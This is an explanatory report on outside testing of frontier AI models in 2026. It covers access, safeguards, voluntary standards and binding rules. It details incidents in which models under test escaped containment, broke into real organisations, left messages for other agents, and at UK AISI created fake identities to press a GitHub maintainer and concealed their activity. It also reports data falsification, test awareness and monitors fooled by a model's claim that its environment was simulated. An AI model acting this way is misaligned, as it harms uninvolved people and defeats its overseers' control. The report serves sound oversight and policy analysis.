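# Outside testing of frontier AI: reviews of testing practice, voluntary standards and whether they bind

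## How outside testing of frontier models works

In third-party evaluation, an AI company lets an outside organisation test its models or examine its safety work. This matters most at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies also test their own models. An outsider can check a company's claims, bring independent methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, calls these uses confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

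Outside testing of frontier models depends on agreement, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) reports that no law yet requires it. Whether agreement is enough became a pressing question that summer, when models under test reached the real internet and broke into real systems. Companies, evaluators and a government institute each promised separately to review how they test.

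In 2023, the nonprofit METR tried out OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, work it described in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* as informal pilots without formal access commitments. In August 2024, both companies signed memorandums giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Those agreements continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their own in May 2026.

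### What evaluators examine, and who they are

Many outside tests measure a model's abilities, such as finding a flaw in a browser or helping a novice work with a virus. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risk, runs tests of the second kind. Under its published rules, it asks some companies to cover its costs, does other assessments without payment, and discloses in each public report which arrangement applied. Irregular, a security company, tests hacking ability. So does CAISSI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST that was called CAISI until 2026. CAISSI also covers biological and chemical weapons and works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

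Some outside tests examine a model's behaviour, meaning what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, rather than its abilities. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests both behaviour and abilities. Behavioural results are harder to interpret than ability results, since a model that completes a hacking task has at least shown that it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the company's September model, includes Apollo's results from a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Given this level of awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded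 that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

An evaluator may also examine the company. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, measures models' abilities and reviews companies' own risk assessments. It is funded by donations, including from UK AISI, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a lot of free model access, and NPR noted that METR has acknowledged this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind a standard for evaluation terms called AEF-1. To study company practice, evaluators need documents and conversations with staff as well as model access. This is the argument for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with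 access to people, code and unreleased models.

NPR quotes one estimate that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. Most are nonprofits, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found that who should fund them was still unsettled. OpenAI says it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. That last condition removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors still have an incentive to secure the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that many assessors are so small that depending on the companies they assess could threaten their objectivity.

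### Scope and access

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements for outside testing. An outside team may apply its own methods to a risk such as hacking, individual experts may try the model on tasks from their own field and score its help, or assessors may review the company's methods without repeating its tests. OpenAI chose a methods review for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download and modify. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, the company retrained it for harm and asked assessors to criticise the procedure. Few outsiders have the computing power to run this experiment themselves. OpenAI changed parts of the procedure on the assessors' advice and published its reasons for rejecting their other recommendations.

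The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the METR researchers directly involved know which developer's model they have, and they discuss it by codename.

Outside evaluators seldom have access to a model for long. SecureBio (2026) had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra but gave it only four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Apollo's test of Astra lasted three days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators put up with this because the companies "have all the bargaining power."

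How much of a model testers can see matters, as well as how long they have access to it. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, but had not been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's. It therefore had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the baseline when comparing how often models recognised a test. Apollo Research (2026) has argued that evaluators will need to see further inside models as the models get better at telling tests from real use.

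### Lowered safeguards and containment

Companies normally put filters around a model to block hazardous requests and train the model itself to refuse them. They usually switch off some of these safeguards for high-risk evaluations, which test dangerous abilities such as hacking. They may disable only the filters, or they may supply a variant of the model that answers any request, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only" and SecureBio calls "railfree". According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI has also received such variants.

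A refusal hides what the model could do for someone who got past it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking the model to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening DNA-synthesis firms apply to orders. The version OpenAI meant to launch refused outright, so testing it alone would have missed the ability that the railfree version showed. The railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before, though its method would be inconvenient to use in practice.

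Testing a model with its safeguards lowered gives less evidence about how the finished product will behave. Because SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off, it could draw no clear conclusion about how reliably the finished product would refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio did test the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best performers.

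Capture-the-flag exercises are a common way to test hacking ability. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, on a simulated network or behind a program's defences, and the model proves it has broken in by producing the text. This is easy to score, but the model gets credit however it obtains the flag, even by cheating. ExploitGym, a public collection of 869 exercises, therefore requires the model to obtain a freshly generated flag by running its own code on the target, and a separate AI judge must confirm that the model used the intended flaw.

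Testers have had to make such exercises harder. OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag suite because recent models could solve nearly all of it. Irregular instead tested Astra on real software and hardware, where it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful attacks exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

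In a test like this, the model is told to attack and has the skill to succeed, and the company has removed much of what would ordinarily stop it. The remaining protection is containment, the technical barriers that keep the model from affecting anything outside the test. Irregular reported that its Astra tests ran in sealed environments without public internet access. The current version of ExploitGym stays offline throughout and does not let the model install software while it works.

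Telling the model to stay within bounds is a weaker protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company added tempting but off-limits targets to ExploitGym's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra did go out of bounds when UK AISI simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs where the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 where they ruled it out more explicitly. No real system was within reach, and Astra often suspected as much, so its conduct on a live network may differ; UK AISI is still investigating. Even the lower rate would mean about four such attacks in every thousand tests.

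OpenAI also believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began in one of OpenAI's own ExploitGym runs. If OpenAI is right, removing those safeguards, which makes such a test informative, also allowed the break-in to happen.

### Reports and the release decision

The public may learn of the results from the company's system card, which tends to give each evaluator a few paragraphs, and from the evaluator's own report, which usually needs the company's consent. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it has published require advance written approval and treat as confidential both the agreement's terms and anything that comes out of a model not yet released to the public. Because this covers individual versions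 and snapshots, findings from a helpful-only variant that is never released would, on a plain reading, stay confidential until OpenAI agreed otherwise.

Under SecureBio's rules, by contrast, a developer may identify confidential business information for removal but may not remove results because they are unflattering. A redaction right, the company's contractual power to remove material before publication, can thus be narrow or broad, and readers cannot tell which unless someone publishes the terms.

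The company alone then decides whether to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, a threshold in its Preparedness Framework that calls for stronger safeguards. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. On 1 September it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's leadership made the decision after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo and UK AISI had all contributed evidence, but none of them had a vote. Hashim had objected to this practice in April in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government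 evals*, writing that no frontier developer should be the one to decide.

### Kinds of rule, and what makes one binding

The Preparedness Framework is an internal policy that OpenAI wrote, interprets and can rewrite. It may be a serious commitment, but it is not binding if "binding" means that someone other than OpenAI can impose a consequence for breaking it.

A contract is binding, but only on the parties to it. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the evaluator must maintain secrecy and obtain prior approval. A clause guaranteeing 20 days of access would be equally binding on the company, if an evaluator could get one and was willing to sue the company it relies on for access.

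Published guidance is less demanding. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out good practice for third-party evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued it on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document does not cover tests of AI agents or safeguards, so it does not apply to the kind of hacking test that went wrong in the summer. CAISSI has issued its own "key practices" on preparing for incidents.

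Formal standards come from recognised bodies such as ISO and IEC, through a slower process of drafting and consensus. NIST has proposed a first draft of a standard on AI testing, which it intends as a general framework without detailed prescriptions. After handing the draft over, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor. A newer body, the Appia Foundation, aims to turn such standards into practical assessments. OpenAI helped to found it, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Another standard, AEF-1, comes from an association of evaluators. All of these standards are voluntary, so no law requires anyone to follow them, but parties can adopt one in a contract and a legislature can write one into law.

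Only a statute can bind companies that have made no voluntary commitments, and there is little legislation on outside testing so far. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, NPR reports. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice goes further and names situations that call for independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie point out.

A rule's label is therefore a poor guide to its force. It is more useful to ask who wrote the rule, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, and what the public learns. A rule can be strong on some of these counts and weak on others, as when SecureBio lost one of the five days with Astra that it had agreed on with OpenAI. SecureBio could count the days itself, and the public learned of the shortfall because SecureBio follows a standard that asks for disclosure. But the release still went ahead, and SecureBio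 was the one that had to make do with a smaller assessment.

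## The Irregular test failures and the promises to review testing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's live systems. It called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI had cut the test off from the internet, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also left messages for one another as files on that service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not plan to release. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to a commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication.

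OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar escapes in its own hacking tests, some of which outside evaluators had built or helped to run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises set up by Irregular. A week later, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests. Irregular tests unreleased models for several competing companies, so a fault in its environments could affect all of them.

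### What went wrong in the tests

Anthropic told its models in the prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the live internet. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off its usual filters and monitoring, though the models still had their safety training.

One of Irregular's exercises tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database (one in everyday use). Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers made up a name for the employer and checked that no real company or website used it, but missed a little-known site with a matching domain. The instructions gave the model the fictional name and the internal network addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs the model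 stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it targeted the real site.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found a real company with the same name online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, and it carried on each time.

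An OpenAI model also attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the model then found and used credentials to operate the site, and that Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data.

Anthropic's other two cases did not involve a matching name. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One was a security company's automated scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that its surroundings were staged, partly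 because the computers showed the year as 2026.

An unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic described the methods in all three cases as basic. The victims' weak security made the intrusions easy, and the damage was limited because each model was still only trying to win its exercise.

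### How the intrusions came to light

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, saw signs of internet access the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest of these intrusions dated from April. Irregular had not known about the open connection either. It notified OpenAI of the intrusion involving OpenAI's models on 29 July.

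The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents accounted for six of them. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to search the records. The search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Irregular had built that test too. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs and was the earliest known intrusion, six months before the review.

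Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but four known cases are few to test a search on. Using Claude as the reviewer also raises some concern. In a trial by Anthropic, new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the PyPI incident because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The wide search did catch that incident.

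OpenAI based its account of the Irregular case on Irregular's ongoing investigation. OpenAI did not report a search comparable to Anthropic's, although Anthropic had urged other companies to do one.

### Rare failures in thousands of runs

Irregular wrote that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

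Suppose the rate were exactly 1 incident in 10,000 runs and each run were independent. The probability of no incident in 5,000 runs would be 0.9999^5,000, or about 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one. Over four such rounds of testing, that chance rises to about 86%.

The real rate may well be lower. Anthropic first counted six such runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which would give a 19% chance of at least one failure over 5,000 runs, though Anthropic and Irregular were counting different sets of runs. The runs also aren't really independent, since four of the six came from the same exercise. This suggests that a badly designed exercise fails repeatedly, while a sound one may never fail. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular exercise, and checking the design of each one is more useful than the average suggests.

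Rare failures are also hard to catch by sampling. If six runs have gone wrong and someone reads a random 1% of all transcripts, they have about a 6% chance of picking at least one of the six. A 50% chance would require reading about 11% of the transcripts, or more than 15,000 in Anthropic's first search. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

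Even someone reading the right transcript might miss the problem. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Irregular found that the problem usually began late, often after hundreds of steps. The log of a hacking test is also full of attacks, nearly all of them legitimate.

That comparison applies to reading transcripts, but it is less convincing for a test that should have no internet connection, where any outside traffic is a warning sign whatever the model was doing. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test was a matter of "basic control measures."

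Irregular argues that some tests need internet access, since real attackers use it and a test without it may understate what a model can do. This is a serious argument for allowing supervised access in certain tests. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in the tests where models went out of bounds that summer. But the argument doesn't justify what happened at Irregular, where the models had been told they had no internet access and their developers believed this. Nobody was measuring what the models could do with a connection or watching for the harm it might cause.

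### How each company explained the fault

Anthropic attributed the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and to a "misconfiguration", which call for different remedies. If Irregular left the internet on because it thought the test required it, while Anthropic assumed it was off, a written description of the setup could have exposed the disagreement. If nobody wanted the connection, the description would have looked correct, and only a test of the network would have found the fault. Irregular wrote that the access was unintentional, but it also promised to agree each exercise's setup with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", so its account is consistent with either explanation.

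OpenAI called the fault a misconfiguration and stressed that the model had not needed a sophisticated escape. It also wrote that the testing controls and the models' growing abilities had together let the models go beyond the intended boundaries. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular attributed the matching name to a human oversight and most of the other problems to its controls on internet access.

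The companies also disagree about the models' part in the incidents. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend), because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

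Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped on its own kept attacking in most of its reruns, so the good behaviour reported in July may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attacks.

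Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because models may behave differently on the real internet. It believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented all four incidents.

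Irregular wrote that the matching-name case revealed nothing notable about any model's abilities or behaviour, because the site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could break in. That is a reasonable point about ability, but it doesn't settle whether a model will stop once it has reason to think its target is real. Anthropic's models differed considerably on this.

### The missing total

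Before publishing its findings, Irregular declined to tell reporters whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In its August post, Irregular wrote that "a few" customers were involved and that models had attacked the real domain in "a handful of cases", but it gave no total for incidents, customers or victims. Readers also cannot calculate a total from "fewer than 1 in 10,000" without the number of simulations.

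Irregular also maintained that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue, that this issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that the cases were therefore "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three original incidents, and different victims. The common factor was the unintended internet connection.

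Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, similarly objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also pointed out that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the obscurity of the domain, and the chance that someone registers a matching domain after an exercise has been designed. Irregular did not specify which explanation applied, and its plan to recheck names before every run would directly address only the last. More broadly, Woodward complained that an outsider could not check anything in Irregular's post.

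Irregular stated in its post that affected third parties had been notified, though it gave no details. One of The Record's criticisms, that Irregular had not said whether they were notified, therefore seems unfair. None of the companies has said whether it informed regulators. The organisations whose systems the models entered had never agreed to take part in a test.

The total number of runs affected by a fault matters to other customers as well as to the public. SC Media's commentary argues that a tester should keep a dated record of every run, showing the version of the environment, its network settings and the safeguards in force. When a fault turns up, the tester could tell each customer which of its past runs were exposed. With such records, Irregular could have counted the runs that passed through the faulty setup, whether or not it chose to publish the number. The commentary also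 argues that contracts should require testers to warn customers of any serious fault in shared equipment, even if it came to light in another customer's test. Most contracts, it says, promise a warning only about a customer's own engagement.

### What OpenAI and Irregular promised

OpenAI described the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI in its post of 4 August, then promised to review its own approach to third-party testing "in the coming weeks". It also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators, other AI companies and other groups over the same period to strengthen shared practices for high-risk evaluations.

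The review was to cover how OpenAI:

- identifies higher-risk evaluations and agrees on their scope;
- assesses requests to turn on internet access or lower a model's safeguards;
- sets expectations for isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test;
- arranges for testers to report incidents and pass them up to the right people.

These are sensible subjects, and most of them relate to a failure that summer. But OpenAI named nobody outside the company to carry out or check the review and did not promise to publish the results, so it could keep its promise by completing the review privately. A meeting with institutes, evaluators and competitors would be harder to hold unnoticed.

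Irregular promised an open white paper on best practice for running hacking tests securely, including standards for internet access, but gave no date. OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular also promised to document test setups more clearly, expand human review of what models do, create an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and recheck fictional names before each run. CyberScoop noted that Irregular provided few details of the fixes it had already made. Expanded human review is one of Irregular's main remedies, which is hard to reconcile with its own diagnosis that manual review was insufficient for such volumes of data.

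By 7 August, Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tested and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the testing company Gray Swan, told Semafor that following every existing best practice might no longer be enough and that the field probably needed new ones.

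Anthropic gave more detail about its changes. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and had resumed them by the end of August under written conditions for testers. It also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

On 27 August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. The signatories cited the summer's incidents and asked frontier developers to improve their testing, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). The letter was mainly about strengthening cyber defences and did not replace the discussion of testing practice that OpenAI had promised.

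### What had appeared by December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, four months after OpenAI's post, there was no public sign of the review's results or of the promised meeting.

Two events in September resembled the meeting in form. On 3 September, OpenAI hosted 300 security leaders at its headquarters, but *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the expected announcement concerned wider access to the company's tools. Later that month, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks on a safety framework, but he gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Such talks could include testing practice, but Lehane mentioned only the three companies, not the evaluators and government institutes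 that run many of the tests in question and were central to the August promise.

In September, OpenAI published a set of priorities and principles for outside assessors. This is the nearest thing to a result of its August review, though OpenAI has not presented it as one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counted four areas of work and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists among the principles clearly defined and agreed requests, access in proportion to the task, and competent, independent evaluators. These overlap with the part of the August list about agreeing on scope. The published summaries do not mention rules for internet access, monitoring or stopping a test.

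OpenAI has published much more about containment in its own research. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing, and attempts by the company's strongest models to break out of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, follows a model from research through internal use to public release and has a separate section on incidents. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now monitors all use of its frontier models in research, and a central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

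That last measure addressed a weakness OpenAI had seen in its own systems. On 20 September, a model in training got a question through to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

In August, OpenAI promised to ask about isolation, monitoring and stop conditions at outside testers, among other things. It has since publicly answered those questions for its own laboratory. According to 日本時事新聞's detailed summary, however, the November document describes outside testing as a step before the release of the most capable models. The summary does not mention the review of third-party testing or the meeting. OpenAI may have applied the new controls to its testers privately, through contracts or technical requirements, but outsiders have no way to tell.

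There was no news of Irregular's white paper by 6 December either. OpenAI kept using Irregular after the failures, including for the sealed tests of Astra. The standards for deciding when a test may go back online remained unpublished.

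## The UK AI Security Institute's incident and its changes

On 4 August 2026, the day OpenAI promised its review, UK AISI disclosed an incident of its own. The institute had repeatedly and deliberately connected models to the internet during tests, unlike Irregular, which had done so by mistake. It therefore had to review that choice.

### What the agents did

The exercise compared an existing cyber range, a simulated network that imitates real systems, with a new one. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted the challenge 122 times in all. OpenAI explained in its own account that the models had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. UK AISI left live internet access on so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would,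 and it switched off the companies' filters for hacking requests. It did not tell the models what they could and could not do online.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. UK AISI found none in the remaining 44 runs, which involved five other models.

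In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on the code-sharing platform GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent.

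The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

The agents also affected one another's runs. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The failures in the ten runs were therefore not independent, and nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave if other agents had left nothing for it to find.

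### Detection and the pause

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. They stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

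The response was fast, but the alert came three days after the activity began. It came from general security monitoring because UK AISI had no monitoring of the test itself. An agent that avoided Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Reading transcripts even occasionally could have helped at UK AISI. Someone who picked five of the 43 Mythos 5 transcripts at random would have had about a 71% chance of including at least one of the nine bad runs, though the chance would have been lower before all nine had happened. Sampling would probably have missed Irregular's failures, which were very rare.

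Before publishing, the institute notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to contact the users involved. The institute contacted OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations but continued other work. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That testing included the simulated challenges in which Astra attacked open-source projects but could not reach any real ones.

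### Causes and the three changes

UK AISI's 35-page technical report lists five factors that may have contributed to the incident, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One was the lack of instructions about the internet. The institute had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models that already had alignment training.

Mistakes in the task also contributed. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going out of scope. These mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

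The institute also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published a post reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to AISI's index of posts. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it showed that models were looking for methods the test designers had not intended.

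UK AISI promised three changes:

- **Tighter internet controls.** Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and cyber ranges get fine-grained controls over which connections an agent can make.
- **Real-time monitoring.** New monitors watch an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Redesigned evaluations and environments.** Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its remit and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the task is correctly specified and that the intended route to a solution works.

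The institute said it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Its hacking tests had lacked them, although a loosely restricted network connection could do the most damage there.

On 1 October, UK AISI announced in an update, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that all three changes were in place. It had committed to making them before resuming its riskiest tests. The institute worked on them with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, and also changed how it makes decisions about risk during an evaluation.

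That week, about nine weeks after it stopped the July runs, UK AISI resumed "most evaluation activity", which implies that some evaluations were still on hold. It described the completed work as a first phase, so further security work remained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) provides some outside confirmation of the first change, noting that internet access had been standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time of the incident and no longer was.

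### Realism against containment

Irregular argues that a sealed test may understate a model's abilities. This argument is stronger for a government institute, because a government that relied on an understated result could underestimate the threat and falsely reassure defenders. This is the main reason UK AISI allowed access, and it is a good one, since the institute's job is to find out what models can do.

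The open connection also let UK AISI observe models deceiving real people without being instructed to, which it had not seen before. A simulation might have produced weaker evidence, because a model may treat its victims differently if it believes they are imaginary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the July test in simulation for the institute and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

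The first argument for containment is that the people the agents contacted, including the GitHub maintainer, had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Monitoring that raises an alarm afterwards does little for them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an NCSC statement on the summer's incidents that relying on detection alone after the fact "will not be enough".

Internet access made the July tests more realistic, but it also made the results harder to interpret. UK AISI wanted to compare two ranges, which requires keeping the runs separate, but the agents were passing accounts and instructions to one another through GitHub.

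The institute could have learned much of what it did without a live connection. In the re-created test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They concluded that evaluators should treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the model's grounds for believing it was in one were often invalid.

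The evidence is mixed on whether clearer instructions make it safe to leave internet access on during tests. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra almost never attacked outside projects once the rules excluded the internet more explicitly. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall when researchers repeatedly edited the summary of its progress to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. These results don't contradict each other, because telling a model that a target is real is different from forbidding the attack. But an evaluator testing a new model cannot know beforehand how well it will respond to either.

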